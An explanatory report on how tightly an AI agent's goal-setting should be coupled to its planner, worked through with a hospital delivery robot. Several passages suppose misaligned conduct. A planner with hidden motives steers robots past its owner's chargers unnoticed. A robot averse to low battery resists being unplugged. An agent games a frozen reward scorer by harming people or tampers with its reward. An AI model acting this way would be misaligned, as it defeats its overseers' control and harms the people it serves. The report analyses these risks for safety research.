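# Whether an AI agent's goal-setting should be coupled to its planning machinery

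## What does it mean to couple goal-setting and planning?

An AI agent is a system that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them to achieve goals. Any such agent needs a goal-setting process, which creates, ranks, adopts or drops its goals, and a planner, which searches for actions likely to achieve a given goal. Designers of general agents, which handle many kinds of task, disagree about how the two should fit together. Some make them separate parts and pass little more than the goal between them, while others build them as one integrated system.

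How closely goal-setting is coupled to planning can affect an agent's competence, its goal stability and people's ability to correct it. A planner without information about what matters may waste effort, while one built closely around one set of motives may serve other goals badly. Goal stability is the persistence of an agent's final goals as it learns, acts or modifies itself. To correct an agent, people need a part of it they can change, and the change has to affect what the agent does.

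### A delivery robot

A robot that carries medicines, meals and post around a large hospital has to decide which deliveries matter most, when to recharge, and which corridors and lifts to use. Ranking the deliveries is clearly goal-setting, and choosing the route is clearly planning. Recharging is a useful case because it could count as either.

To choose a route, the planner needs a world model, which is the part of the agent that predicts what its actions will lead to. The robot's world model might include a floor plan, the usual wait at each lift and how fast the battery drains under load. It could predict that the battery will die outside the kitchen in nine minutes, but it doesn't rank that outcome as better or worse than any other.

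The ranking has to come from somewhere else. Designers often write it as a reward function, a rule that scores states or outcomes, and use it to train an agent or to choose its actions. For example, the hospital's engineers might give the robot 10 points for each parcel it delivers, subtract 1 point for every minute a parcel is late, and subtract 100 if the robot's battery runs out in a corridor.

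A value function estimates the total future reward that the agent can expect from a state. It can be written V(s) = E[r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + …], where s is the present state, each r is the reward at a later step, and E is the average over possible outcomes. (Many designs also shrink distant rewards by a discount factor.) Suppose the robot is outside the pharmacy with three parcels, none of them late. The reward function gives 0 at this moment because the robot has delivered nothing yet. With a full battery, the value of the state is about 30, for three punctual deliveries. With a nearly empty battery, the robot has to charge first, and if that makes each parcel five minutes late, the value falls to 30 − 15 = 15.

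So the number 15 mixes the engineers' scoring with facts about batteries and corridors. If the engineers stop penalising lateness, the floor plan will still be right, but the stored 15 will be wrong and should be 30.

A reward function also puts everything on one scale. With the numbers above, a hundred minutes of lateness is exactly as bad as a flat battery. Beaudoin and Sloman (1991), in *A Proposal for a Study of Motive Processing*, denied that human motives work like this. They argued that a person's concern for her health and her concern for her friendships may each rank her options without sharing a common unit, so often only a partial ordering is possible. For a robot, engineers can choose how much of one thing counts as much as another. They can also write its goals as a list with priorities or as a set of rules, and the question of coupling arises for all of these.

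### Final goals and subgoals

An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and a subgoal because it helps to achieve another goal. Beaudoin and Sloman similarly called a goal's importance derivative when the goal is a means to something else that matters, and non-derivative when the goal matters intrinsically. They noticed that a subgoal of a very important goal may not be very important itself if the agent can achieve that goal another way. For example, delivering insulin to ward 6 may be the most pressing task in the building, but the agent doesn't need lift B for the delivery as long as lift C works.

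The 100-point penalty makes staying charged a final goal for the robot, alongside the deliveries. If the engineers remove the penalty, the robot will still visit its charger, because the planner can work out that a flat robot delivers nothing. On most days an observer couldn't tell the two versions apart. They behave differently when delivering the last parcel would use up the last of the charge. If charging is only a subgoal, the robot delivers the parcel and runs out of charge at the ward door. With the penalty, it turns back, because the delivery earns 10 points and running flat loses 100.

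In both versions the planner produces subgoals. Starting from the insulin, the search finds that the robot has to reach the third floor, which takes a lift, and that it must get to the lobby to take one. The robot then pursues each of these subgoals, though nobody put them on its list. Herbert Simon (1967), in *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition*, described this structure using a program for walking to the 1400 block of a street. That program calls another for walking one block, which in turn calls a step with the left foot and a step with the right, so every step serves the top-level program.

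A planner that only strings motor commands together has no explicit goal to "reach the lobby", even though its plan passes through the lobby. But when a task is too long to plan in one go, the planner has to aim for intermediate stages, which are themselves goals. Even under strict separation, then, a robot sets intermediate goals as it plans, and the separation can protect only its final goals.

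Subgoals also have to end at some point. Simon listed four ways in which a program can finish with one, and all of them carry over to a search for a route:

- achievement: the search stops when it has found the quickest route;
- satisficing (his word for accepting what is good enough): it stops at any route under ten minutes;
- impatience: it stops after two seconds and takes the best route so far;
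- discouragement: it stops when a certain set of methods has failed.

A subgoal can also become pointless because the goal it served no longer applies. Beaudoin and Sloman gave the example of an agent trying to save a baby who has just died. The agent has to know which of its actions served that goal so that it can drop them, and Beaudoin and Sloman suggested that it may need an index linking actions to motives. Similarly, if the pharmacy cancels the insulin, the robot should cancel its trip to the lift. Without the link, it would carry on to the lobby for no reason, and someone watching could not tell the leftover subgoal from a final goal.

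### Three kinds of coupling

The claim that goal-setting and planning are, or should be, coupled can mean at least three things, and an argument for one often doesn't support the others. The classification below is original to this report.

**Shared representation** means that one structure stores both the agent's goals and its knowledge of the world. For example, the robot might have a single table instead of a list of deliveries and a floor plan. The table, which is a value function, holds a number for every combination of place, charge and cargo, and the robot always moves to the neighbouring state with the highest number. This may work very well, but no entry in the table records that insulin outranks post or where the lifts are.

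**Modulation** means that the agent's motivational state changes how the planner searches. At 80 per cent charge, the robot might compare forty routes and take the quickest. At 8 per cent, it might consider only routes that pass the charger and take the first that is good enough. In Simon's terms, urgency has moved the search from achievement to satisficing.

**Write access** means that planning can change the goals it serves. For example, when the hospital robot's planner finds no way to get lunch to ward 9 before noon, it removes ward 9 from the list. Producing subgoals or reporting a failure does not count as write access, because neither changes the original goal. In a simulation that Beaudoin and Sloman proposed, a "nursemaid" program looks after robot babies by sending orders to simple robot nannies. A nanny ordered to fetch a baby from another section of the nursery reports back that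 it has failed, and the nursemaid then decides what to do about the baby. The hospital robot would work the same way if its planner reported "no route before noon" and a separate process, or a nurse, decided whether ward 9 stays on the list.

A design can have any one of these without the other two. For example, a robot has only modulation if its goals are a fixed list that only the staff can edit, its floor plan is stored in a separate file, and a low battery narrows its route search. The robot can't change its goals, and nothing mixes them with the map, but its motivation still affects the planning process itself.

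Shared representation can also occur alone. If the table is fixed at the factory and the robot reads it by the same rule at every level of charge, the robot still heads for the charger when it runs low, because the table holds higher numbers in that direction. But the way it searches never varies, and its planning never changes the table. Write access occurs alone if the robot keeps its delivery list separate from its floor plan, runs the same exhaustive search every time, and lets the planner delete any delivery for which it finds no route.

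Showing that urgency helps a hurried planner supports modulation, but gives no reason to let the planner edit the list of goals. A separated design can even include some modulation and remain separated, by passing the planner an urgency figure with each goal.

### Where the question comes from

Philosophers have divided action along these lines since Aristotle. In his practical syllogism, one premise gives the agent's goal and another gives the agent's view of how to attain it. Donald Davidson held in the 1960s that having an intention consists in having a desire and a belief that match these two premises, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* entry. On this view, the robot's list holds its desires, its world model holds its beliefs, and the two together explain what it does.

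Many philosophers of action now think this account omits intentions. Michael Bratman argued in 1987 that intentions do not reduce to desires and beliefs, because they have their own role in long-term planning and in guiding action. If a robot has decided to take the insulin first, that decision is in neither its ranking of deliveries nor its floor plan. Goal-setting produces the decision and planning starts from it, so it is not obvious which part of the machine should hold it.

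Simon approached the problem through psychology, in response to an objection from the psychologist Ulric Neisser. Neisser had argued in 1963 that human thinking always involves some feeling and serves many motives at once, and that computer programs lacked both traits. Simon agreed that most programs of the day appeared to follow a single top-level goal. He proposed keeping their basic design, a processor that does only a few things at a time, and adding ways to share that processor among several goals.

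The simplest arrangement is a queue, in which a new goal waits until the current one is finished. Simon noted that this requires the goals together to take up only a small part of the time available, and each to arise well before it becomes critical. Hunger, for example, has to start while there is still time to look for food. If the surroundings change too fast for a queue, the system needs a process that keeps watch more or less continuously during the main work and can interrupt it. For hunger and thirst, Simon described a drive that rises with the hours of deprivation and interrupts other activity when it reaches a threshold. A robot that abandons its round at 15 per cent charge, and perhaps resumes it later, works the same way.

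Simon identified this interruption mechanism with emotion, and he used "motivation" for whatever controls attention at a given time. The coupling he described is fairly limited compared with an interwoven design, because an interrupt changes which goal the machinery is working on without changing how it works, as modulation does. On his account, motivation affects learning only by determining which goals are active and therefore what the organism attends to.

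Simon also saw that practice can make interruption unnecessary. A novice cyclist keeps breaking off a conversation to look at the road, whereas a skilled one follows a single program for talking and keeping her balance. The robot's engineers could similarly replace the battery alarm with a rule that no route may end with less than 15 per cent charge. Simon's account was theoretical. He drew on other people's experiments and could point only to rudimentary versions of the mechanisms in existing programs.

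Sloman and Croucher (1981), in *Why robots will have emotions*, extended the argument to machines. They proposed that emotions arise from interactions between motives, beliefs and perceptions. In their account, something that fulfils or violates one motive, or produces a new one, can disturb processes already under way for other motives. Oatley and Johnson-Laird (1987) grouped this work with Simon's as "conflict theories", which treat emotions as disturbances that accompany interruptions and clashes among goals.

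*What Are Emotion Theories About?* (Sloman, 2004) restated the claim that a robot with limited resources in a fast-changing environment needs quick mechanisms for detecting urgent problems. Because these mechanisms are quick, they are also relatively stupid, and they will sometimes interrupt or modulate a process that was better left alone. For example, the hospital robot's alarm might go off at 15 per cent charge and turn it round when another charger was ten metres ahead. Beaudoin and Sloman described a partial defence, a filter that blocks less insistent motives while the agent is busy with something important and urgent, though they assumed the filter would also make mistakes.

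Many readers took the 1981 paper to claim that intelligence requires emotions. Sloman rejected this, arguing that intelligence may need a mechanism that produces emotions as a side effect without needing the emotions themselves. He found the same error in the neurologist Antonio Damasio's argument from patients with frontal-lobe damage, who lose both emotional capacities and good judgement. Sloman replied that both could depend on a common mechanism without either depending on the other.

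Even if motives interfere with planning in people, it doesn't follow that an engineer should build that interference into an agent. But it may arise in a robot with several goals, a slow processor and an alarm, even if the design doesn't include it.

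## How do designs that keep goals outside the planner work?

People already separate goals from planning when they take professional advice. A patient who asks her doctor how to lower her blood pressure supplies the goal, and the doctor supplies most of the plan. Owen Cotton-Barratt and Raymond Douglas, who write about AI safety, used cases like this to divide agency into four parts:

- goals: what the agent is trying to achieve, such as having a cup of tea;
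- implementation capacity: the ability to act, which for tea means hands and legs;
- situational awareness: an understanding of the world that bears on the goals, such as where the kettle is;
- planning capacity: the ability to choose actions that further the goals, given the situation and the actions available.

A planner provides planning capacity, and a world model provides much of the situational awareness. Cotton-Barratt and Douglas accept that the four parts may be tangled together in a person, and claim only that agents with cleanly separated parts are possible.

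### Borrowing a planner

A **planning advisor** supplies only plans. The actor describes its situation and goal, receives a plan and carries it out. Coaches and therapists often work like this, and so does a chatbot when someone asks it what to do. A **planning oracle** also supplies situational awareness, so the actor brings only its goal and its ability to act. In Cotton-Barratt and Douglas's example, a company brings the goal of maximising shareholder value. Its board of directors understands the business and makes the decisions, and the company then takes formal actions such as appointing a chief executive.

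The hospital robot could use either an advisor or an oracle. With an advisor, it would send its floor plan, battery level and delivery list to a route service. With an oracle, the service would have its own sensors in the corridors, and the robot would send only "insulin to ward 6". This is simpler for the robot, but it leaves the robot without a model of the building to check the plan against.

Neither arrangement needs shared representation, modulation or write access, and simple versions already exist. Google Maps plans routes to destinations that users choose, and many language-model agents start by passing a written goal to a copy of the model.

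A much stronger planner might have **ulterior motives**, meaning goals of its own that distort its plans, much like a human adviser with a conflict of interest. Cotton-Barratt and Douglas think that planning without ulterior motives is possible in principle, because people can work out how a burglar would break into their house without wanting to burgle it. But developers may find it hard to build a strong general planner without accidentally making it goal-directed. They might also add a motive on purpose. For example, if the route service's owner also sells charging time, the service might send robots past the owner's chargers. The hospital might not notice, because each parcel would still arrive.

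Cotton-Barratt and Douglas distinguish this from a planner that merely leaves out certain plans, like a friend who never suggests breaking the law. They are much less worried about such limits, because they think leaving out some kinds of plans is unlikely to turn into active power-seeking.

A reader replied that the parts may not be as interchangeable as the division suggests. Some kinds of situational awareness suit some goals better than others. For instance, a floor plan made for cleaning robots might record every type of floor but omit the wait at each lift. A capable agent also makes plans to improve its awareness. The reader concluded that parts developed together should work better than parts mixed arbitrarily, citing bureaucracies and some AI applications as evidence, but couldn't say how much better.

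This is a good objection to swapping parts freely but a weaker one to keeping them separate. The reader agreed that the parts needn't be in the same subsystem, and engineers can develop separate parts together. Passing information between them still adds overhead, which Cotton-Barratt and Douglas list among their open questions.

### Scoring imagined futures

The route service receives its goal as a short description. An agent can instead hold its goals as a rule for scoring predicted states, and search for the plan with the best score. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, proposed a general architecture of this kind in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022). He offered the paper as a vision for research and had not built a working system.

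If the hospital robot used his architecture, it would choose a move in these steps:

1. The perception module estimates the present state, s[0], from the robot's sensors.
2. The actor, which is the part that searches for actions, proposes a sequence a[0], a[1], …, a[T].
3. The world model predicts where each action leads, using s[t+1] = Pred(s[t], a[t]).
4. The cost module gives each predicted state a number, C(s[t]), and adds the numbers up.
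5. The actor changes the sequence to lower the total, and the robot repeats steps 2 to 5 until it has a cheap plan.
6. The robot carries out the first action or first few actions, looks again, and starts over.

Engineers have used this method, model-predictive control, for decades. In LeCun's version, unlike the classical one, the agent learns its world model and part of its cost. He also wants every module to be differentiable, so that the actor can calculate how a small change in any action would change the total cost and adjust the actions accordingly. That works for steering and speed, but no small change turns taking lift B into taking lift C, so for such choices LeCun suggests other methods, such as tree search.

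Costs are like rewards with the sign reversed, so the agent prefers low numbers. LeCun divides the cost of a state into two parts:

C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s)

IC(s) = u₁IC₁(s) + u₂IC₂(s) + … + uₖICₖ(s)

TC(s) = v₁TC₁(s) + v₂TC₂(s) + … + vₗTCₗ(s)

IC is the **intrinsic cost**. Learning never changes its terms, which measure immediate discomfort, such as a low battery, excessive force on a joint or dangerous heat. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) also includes violations of built-in rules of behaviour. TC is the **critic**, or trainable cost, which predicts future intrinsic cost. It learns from a memory of past states and what followed them. In the simplest scheme, training reduces the squared difference between the critic's output for a state and the intrinsic cost the agent later incurred. The u's and v's are the weights on the terms.

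Suppose the robot can end its next few moves either outside the kitchen or at the charger, the moves to each score the same, and every weight is set to 1. Outside the kitchen, the robot would be on time but low on charge. The battery term might be 2, the lateness term 0 and the critic's forecast 30, because robots in that position have often run flat, for a total of 32. At the charger, the robot would be a minute late, with a battery term of 2, a lateness term of 1 and a forecast of 3, for a total of 6. The robot goes to the charger because its total is lower.

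The critic is a kind of value function, so it has shared representation, but the intrinsic cost remains separate from it. The critic can also acquire goals from elsewhere. LeCun describes an agent that watches an expert, infers the expert's apparent goal, and stores it as a new term in the critic. *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models* (2023), a set of notes summarising the architecture, uses changes in the critic to model the influence of culture, norms and other people. The agent's learned values would therefore be in the part that training can change.

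Careful search is slow, and the agent can do it for only one task at a time. LeCun therefore adds a faster mode in which a trained policy goes straight from the present state to an action. The agent trains this policy to imitate the results of its slower planning. In the faster mode, it acts without using its world model or its cost. Its goals are then only implicit in the policy, so if the costs changed, the agent could keep acting on the old ones until someone retrained or reconfigured the policy.

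### The configurator

Another module, the **configurator**, sets up the others for the task at hand. It can direct perception towards lift doors, make the world model predict queues instead of floor polish, and choose the agent's next subgoal. LeCun proposes it because a single adjustable world model can share knowledge between tasks and needs less hardware than a separate model for each task.

The configurator also reintroduces coupling into an otherwise separated design. It adapts perception and prediction to the current goal, so the goal extensively modulates both. It can also set the weights in the cost formula, which changes the robot's priorities without changing any term in the intrinsic cost. In the example above, if the configurator raises the weight on lateness from 1 to 40, the charger's cost becomes 2 + 40 + 3 = 45. The kitchen's cost is still 32, so the robot goes to the kitchen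 with a nearly empty battery.

LeCun saw part of this problem. He insists that the intrinsic cost must be immutable to prevent an "uncontrolled drift towards bad behaviors", and he warns that adjusting it in complex ways could make the basic drives, including any safety guardrails, hard to control. He therefore prefers to adjust the intrinsic cost only through simple weights and to allow more flexible changes to the critic. But his formula allows a weight of zero, which switches a term off. An engineer could prevent this by locking the weights on the safety terms.

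Whether the planner has write access to the goals in this design depends on what drives the configurator, which takes input from every other module. If the configurator lowered the weight on lateness because the actor had found no route that arrives on time, that would count as write access, but choosing subgoals would not. LeCun doesn't settle this. He calls the configurator the most mysterious part of his proposal and leaves open how it would learn to break a task into subgoals.

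No one has reported building the whole architecture. LeCun expected the work to take many years, and Meta AI listed training the critic and the configurator among the unsolved problems. Meta has built and tested parts of the architecture. Its V-JEPA 2 model, released in 2025, learned from video to predict what happens next, and a version of it plans a robot arm's movements by searching for actions whose predicted result resembles a picture of the goal. A person supplies that picture, so the test provides little evidence about intrinsic costs or a configurator.

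### What goes in the fixed part?

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies brain-like designs, accepts much of LeCun's layout but criticizes the proposed contents of the intrinsic cost. LeCun suggests including hunger, pain and curiosity, and Byrnes argues that all three work against human control. For instance, a robot that finds a low battery unpleasant has a reason to stop people from unplugging its charger. LeCun also suggests social terms, such as a low cost when the agent perceives joy in nearby humans. Byrnes thinks nobody knows how to write those terms so that they produce real concern for people.

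To show why, he imagines the obvious approach. People label video clips by how happy the humans in them look, and engineers train a network to reproduce the labels, then freeze it inside the intrinsic cost. An agent could lower this cost by strapping people to beds and giving them heroin until they thanked it. It could also edit films of smiling people and find odd textures that produce extraordinarily good scores.

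The frozen network may be wrong about scenes unlike those it learned from, and the critic may be wrong about plans unlike any in its memory. A powerful planner makes both problems worse, because it searches a huge range of plans for the lowest cost, and a plan that exploits an error can look like the best one available. Keeping goals outside the planner doesn't prevent this, since a planner with no ulterior motive can still do harm if the scoring is wrong. Byrnes conceded that he was filling in details, because LeCun's paper describes the social terms in only a few phrases.

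A reader objected that the intrinsic cost in LeCun's design receives the world model's representation of events instead of raw video. Byrnes replied that this may make things harder. People would have to label internal states that they can't easily read, and those states change as the world model learns, while the intrinsic cost that takes them as input is supposed to stay the same. For example, if an internal signal that used to track lateness came to track distance from the pharmacy, a frozen lateness term would penalise the robot for leaving the pharmacy.

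Other readers offered remedies. One suggested training separate networks to translate the world model's states into readable text. Another proposal was to slow the world model's learning enough for the cost module, and people's understanding of the agent, to keep up. The higher levels might then change little over any five-year period, which is a serious drawback for a machine that is supposed to learn. *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* also proposed changes to the architecture in reply to Byrnes, and argued that looking for faults in the design is useful practice even if nobody builds it.

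### Fixed rewards and learned goals

Byrnes's own model of the brain addresses the problem of a fixed scorer reading a changing world model. It divides the brain into two subsystems. The **Learning Subsystem**, which includes the cortex, starts with no knowledge and builds a world model from experience. The **Steering Subsystem**, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains reactions that evolution has fixed. It can detect pain and sweetness but has no representation of learned concepts such as a birthday party.

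To make a decision, the cortex first generates a thought, such as "I'll go to the café". A large set of learned predictors then turns the thought into a scorecard of things the Steering Subsystem can recognise, for example that a sweet taste is likely soon. The Steering Subsystem combines this scorecard with direct signals such as hunger and pain, and rates the thought as good or bad. A good thought persists and can lead to action, whereas a bad one gives way to another, perhaps "I'll go to the gym". Later experience corrects the predictors, so they can keep translating thoughts into scorecards as the world model changes.

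This learning shapes what the person ends up wanting. On Byrnes's account, people can like or dislike only what they have a concept of, so goals consist of concepts in the learned world model. When something good happens, the brain credits whatever thought is active at the time, which can be the wrong one. Byrnes retells the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett's story of a date on which she took the fluttering in her stomach for love, when she was getting the flu.

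The same process can turn a subgoal into something a person pursues for its own sake. When Byrnes first had a smartphone, he took it out to check Twitter, but after a while he found himself reaching for it without knowing why. He concludes that brains have no built-in division between final and instrumental preferences. If the hospital robot learned this way, it might keep going to the lift lobby after the pharmacy had cancelled the insulin, because the lobby itself had become attractive. Byrnes suggests that a machine could record how each concept acquired its value, but he offers this only as a loose idea.

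This makes the design an intermediate case. The reward function is separate, and *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, which announces Byrnes's 2026 revision of the series, describes it as a slot in the source code that programmers can fill however they like. But the goals that guide everyday planning share a representation with the world model. The Steering Subsystem also modulates planning, since its verdicts determine which thoughts continue, and a bad itch makes it hard to think of anything else.

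Thinking can also change the learned goals to some extent. Byrnes expects people and intelligent machines to notice when two of their preferences conflict and to adjust them. Thinking can't directly change the fixed reward function, although an agent might form a plan to tamper with it and find the plan attractive. Byrnes doesn't see the two subsystems as rival agents, because the Steering Subsystem doesn't understand the world or hold explicit plans for the future, and the Learning Subsystem can't pursue a thought that the Steering Subsystem has rejected.

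In the revision, Byrnes argues that even a desire for justice comes, directly or indirectly, from the Steering Subsystem. He compares the brain with MuZero, a game-playing program that learns from rewards. If its reward were always zero, he points out, it would act randomly forever and never start fighting for justice. The comparison supports his claim that such an algorithm needs a reward from somewhere, but it can't show that the human brain is that kind of algorithm.

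The neuroscience is disputed. The revision lists the evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker among those who would probably reject the idea that the cortex learns from scratch. If they are right, evolution could have built some concepts into the cortex and attached motives to them directly, and the two subsystems would be less distinct. Nobody has built an agent of this kind, and Byrnes says no one knows what to put in the reward slot to make the agent care about people.

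### From drives to a selected goal

CLARION, a model of the human mind that the cognitive scientist Ron Sun and his collaborators have developed since the 1990s, calculates which goal an agent with competing needs will adopt, a step that Byrnes treats more loosely. Its motivational subsystem holds **drives**, which are standing needs such as food, safety, achievement and belonging. A separate metacognitive subsystem, which monitors and adjusts the agent's other processes, selects a goal based on the strengths of the drives. An action-centred subsystem then works out what to do.

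In a standard version, the strength of a drive is

strength = gain × stimulus × deficit + baseline

The stimulus measures how relevant the present situation is to the drive, and the deficit measures how far the drive is from being satisfied. The gain sets how sensitive the agent is to the drive, and the baseline keeps the drive's strength from falling to zero. Suppose the hospital robot has a drive to stay charged, with a gain of 1, a stimulus of 0.5, a deficit of 0.8 and a baseline of 0.1. The strength of that drive is 0.5. A drive to be useful, with values of 1, 1, 0.3 and 0.1 in the same order, has a strength of 0.4.

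The metacognitive subsystem then scores each possible goal by multiplying each drive's strength by the goal's relevance to that drive and adding the results. "Recharge now" might have a relevance of 1 to staying charged and 0 to being useful, which gives 0.5. "Deliver now" has the opposite relevances and scores 0.4. "Deliver by way of the charger" might have relevances of 0.6 and 0.7, so it scores (0.5 × 0.6) + (0.4 × 0.7) = 0.58. This goal is the most likely choice, although it isn't the best one for either drive alone. The selection usually includes some randomness, so a lower-scoring goal is sometimes chosen.

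CLARION stores drives, goals and knowledge of how to act separately, so it largely avoids shared representation. It has a good deal of modulation, because the metacognitive subsystem can also filter information, change learning rates and shift the balance between explicit rules and trained habits. Wilson, Sun and Mathews (2009) used that last mechanism to simulate people who perform badly under pressure. As the drive to avoid a bad outcome became very strong, their model relied less on explicit rules and more on habit, and performed worse. In some versions, the action-centred subsystem can also add and remove goals, which gives it limited write access to them.

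Sun's group has implemented CLARION in software and used it to reproduce the results of many psychological experiments. CLARION is therefore a more developed working model than LeCun's or Byrnes's design, but the simulations cover fairly small tasks and don't test whether goals would stay separate from the planner in a powerful general agent.

### Prediction without goals

In all these designs, the complete agent still has goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) proposes a powerful system that has none, called Scientist AI. It would have a world model that generates theories to explain observations, and an inference machine that uses those theories to answer questions. It would consider many competing theories at once and answer with probabilities, so it could express doubt when the evidence supports several explanations.

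Scientist AI's main safeguard is that developers would train it to match the probabilities that follow from the evidence, and would not reward it for what happens after it answers. A system rewarded for events in the world could gain by giving answers that steer people towards those events, but Scientist AI should gain nothing by doing so. In Cotton-Barratt and Douglas's terms, it would supply situational awareness and leave goals and action to others.

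One proposed use of Scientist AI is as a guardrail for an ordinary agent. If the hospital robot planned to cut through an operating area, Scientist AI would estimate the probability that this would harm someone, and the robot would drop the plan if that probability exceeded a limit. People would define harm and set the limit.

Such a predictor would have no goals and therefore none of the three kinds of coupling, but the agent it guards could still have all three. Someone could also turn the predictor into a planner by repeatedly asking which action would most probably achieve some goal and then carrying out the answers. Bengio and colleagues recognised this risk, which means that the safety of the arrangement depends partly on how people use the predictor.

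Keeping predictions free of goals is also difficult in practice. People write most of the text that a system might learn from with aims of their own, so a predictor has to model goal-directed behaviour without adopting it. The 2025 paper was a research plan and did not report a finished Scientist AI. Bengio launched a non-profit, LawZero, in June 2025 to develop the idea.

### Putting moral limits outside the agent

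GRACE (Governor for Reason-Aligned Containment, 2026) instead separates moral reasoning from instrumental reasoning, or reasoning about how to get something done. A moral module uses explicit reasons and a logic of obligation and permission to determine which broad kinds of action are permissible. A decision-making module, which contains the original agent, looks for the most effective specific action of a permitted kind. A guard then checks that action and blocks it if it breaks the moral module's limits.

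Suppose the hospital robot finds a patient who has fallen in the corridor. The moral module might determine that getting help is the only permissible action. The decision-making module would then find the nearest nurse and work out how to alert them, and the guard would stop the robot if it tried to drive around the patient and continue its deliveries. Because the moral module represents its reasons in symbols, the hospital's staff could see why the robot stopped and dispute or revise the rule.

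The moral module passes its conclusions to the decision-making module, where they influence the search for actions. The decision-making module has no write access to the moral rules. GRACE's designers demonstrated the design with a therapy assistant based on a language model. The demonstration shows how the parts fit together in one setting, but it doesn't establish that the guard would withstand a much more capable agent.

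GRACE is also meant to contain agents of almost any design, including a language model whose goals and knowledge are mixed in one network. In that case, only the moral limits are outside the planner. The agent's other goals could still have all three kinds of coupling, and the guard can catch a harmful plan only if the moral module contains a reason that applies to that plan.

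## How do designs that build motivation into planning work?

A hungry or frightened animal plans differently from a contented one. It notices and remembers different things, and it settles sooner for a plan that is good enough. Some designers of general agents think this is useful, so they build needs into the planning machinery instead of giving it a finished goal.

### From Psi to OpenPsi

In the 1990s the German psychologist Dietrich Dörner developed Psi, a theory that treats the mind as a system for keeping an organism's needs satisfied. Joscha Bach, a cognitive scientist, turned it into a software architecture called MicroPsi. Ben Goertzel, an artificial general intelligence researcher, and his collaborators then adapted it for their OpenCog project as OpenPsi. *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025) compares MicroPsi with other architectures and argues that MicroPsi specifies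 where goals come from, which is the part that task-centred designs specify least.

In MicroPsi, goals come from needs. A need is like a tank that slowly drains and certain events refill. Needs can be physiological (food, rest), social (belonging to a group, relieving someone's suffering) or cognitive (becoming competent, reducing uncertainty). The agent makes an event its goal because it expects the event to refill a tank or stop one from emptying.

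When a need falls short of its target, the shortfall produces an **urge**. A 2019 version of the model calculates it as

urge = weight × (1 − level)²

where the level runs from 0 (empty) to 1 (full). Because of the square, a small shortfall hardly matters and a large one matters a lot. The model calculates urgency separately, because even a weak need may have only a short time in which the agent can satisfy it:

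urgency = weight × ((k − time left) / k)²

Here k is the length of time before a deadline at which the deadline starts to count.

An urge activates memories connected with its need, which makes them easier to retrieve. The urges together also set the agent's **modulators**, which are adjustable parameters of its thinking. Bach (2015), in *MicroPsi FutureAI Spring 2016*, places four of them beside the urges in the agent's motivational system:

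- arousal: how ready the agent is to act, and how fast it reacts;
- resolution: how much detail it considers, which makes its plans more accurate but slower;
- selection threshold: how much stronger a rival motive must be before it displaces the current one;
- securing rate: how often the agent checks its surroundings.

The 2019 version renames some of these and adds two more, for how pleasant the situation is and how much control the agent has over it. Emotions in the model are labels for states, not separate parts. Joy, for example, is a state in which valence (the pleasantness setting) is positive and arousal is high.

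Competence affects how boldly the agent plans. Bach, in *Functional Modeling of Personality Properties Based on Motivational Traits*, distinguishes skill at a particular task from a general ability to cope, which gives the agent a rule of thumb for how much risk to take. If the hospital robot had just failed three deliveries in a row, it would be more cautious on the fourth, even on a route it knew well.

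### One cycle with a low battery

Suppose the robot is carrying lunch to a ward. It has 10 per cent of its charge left and will run flat in nine minutes. Both of its needs have a weight of 1, and k is 30 minutes.

| Need | Level | Urge | Time left | Urgency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay charged | 0.1 | 0.81 | 9 minutes | 0.49 |
| Deliver lunch | 0.5 | 0.25 | 24 minutes | 0.04 |

To calculate its arousal, the robot first combines its two urges. MicroPsi keeps the total from exceeding a ceiling, here 1, by multiplying the second urge by the room left above the first, so the combined urge is 0.81 + (0.19 × 0.25) = 0.86. The same method gives a combined urgency of 0.51. Arousal is the combined urge plus the combined urgency, minus 1, which is 0.37 on a scale from −1 to 1. With the battery at 90 per cent and no deadline for charging, arousal would have been −0.70.

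Resolution rises with the strength of the leading urge and falls with its urgency. If the rule is a plain subtraction, the robot's resolution is 0.81 − 0.49 = 0.32. A stationary robot with the same charge might have 27 minutes left and a resolution of 0.80. Its need to charge would be just as strong, but it would have enough time to plan carefully.

Resolution in MicroPsi controls how far activation spreads through memory. At a resolution of 0.32, activation might reach the two nearest chargers and the corridors leading to them, but not the usual wait at each lift. The robot takes the best of the few routes it has retrieved. At 0.80, it would also have considered the wait at each lift, and might have dropped off the lunch on the way.

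The selection threshold matters once the robot is charging. Suppose the lunch is late and the urge to deliver it has grown to 0.45. With no threshold, the robot leaves as soon as its urge to charge drops below 0.45, at about 33 per cent battery. A few metres down the corridor, the battery falls back below 33 per cent and the robot returns to the charger. With a threshold of 0.2, it keeps charging until the battery is half full, and charging can't interrupt the delivery again until the battery is below about 19 per cent.

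The securing rate, which is how often the agent checks its surroundings, falls as the leading motive becomes stronger and more urgent, so a robot in a great hurry would check the corridor less often. That might suit an animal running from a predator, but engineers building a hospital robot would probably want to prevent the modulators from affecting collision sensing.

When the robot charges, its battery level rises towards the target and it receives a reward signal, which strengthens the link between the charger and the need for power. The robot will then recall the charger faster the next time its battery is low. It therefore stores its learned goals as links in the same memory that holds its knowledge of the building, a form of shared representation.

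MicroPsi's planner can adopt and drop goals that serve a need, but it can't delete the need itself, because all the needs are hard-wired (Schaat, Doblhammer and Dietrich, 2014, *A Multi-level Model of Motivations and Valuations for Cognitive Agents*). It can, however, change how satisfied some needs are. In the 2019 version, thinking about an expected event can partly satisfy or frustrate a need, and the effect is larger if the event is certain and soon. An agent that plans a visit to friends might feel less lonely before it sets off, and so give the visit a lower priority. Engineers would have to switch this effect off for a need such as battery charge, because imagining a recharge doesn't supply any power.

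In *OpenPsi*, Cai, Goertzel and colleagues put part of Dörner's theory into equations, borrowed some techniques from MicroPsi, and used the result to control a virtual robot in a game. This shows that the mechanism can control an agent in a small world whose designers decide which needs matter.

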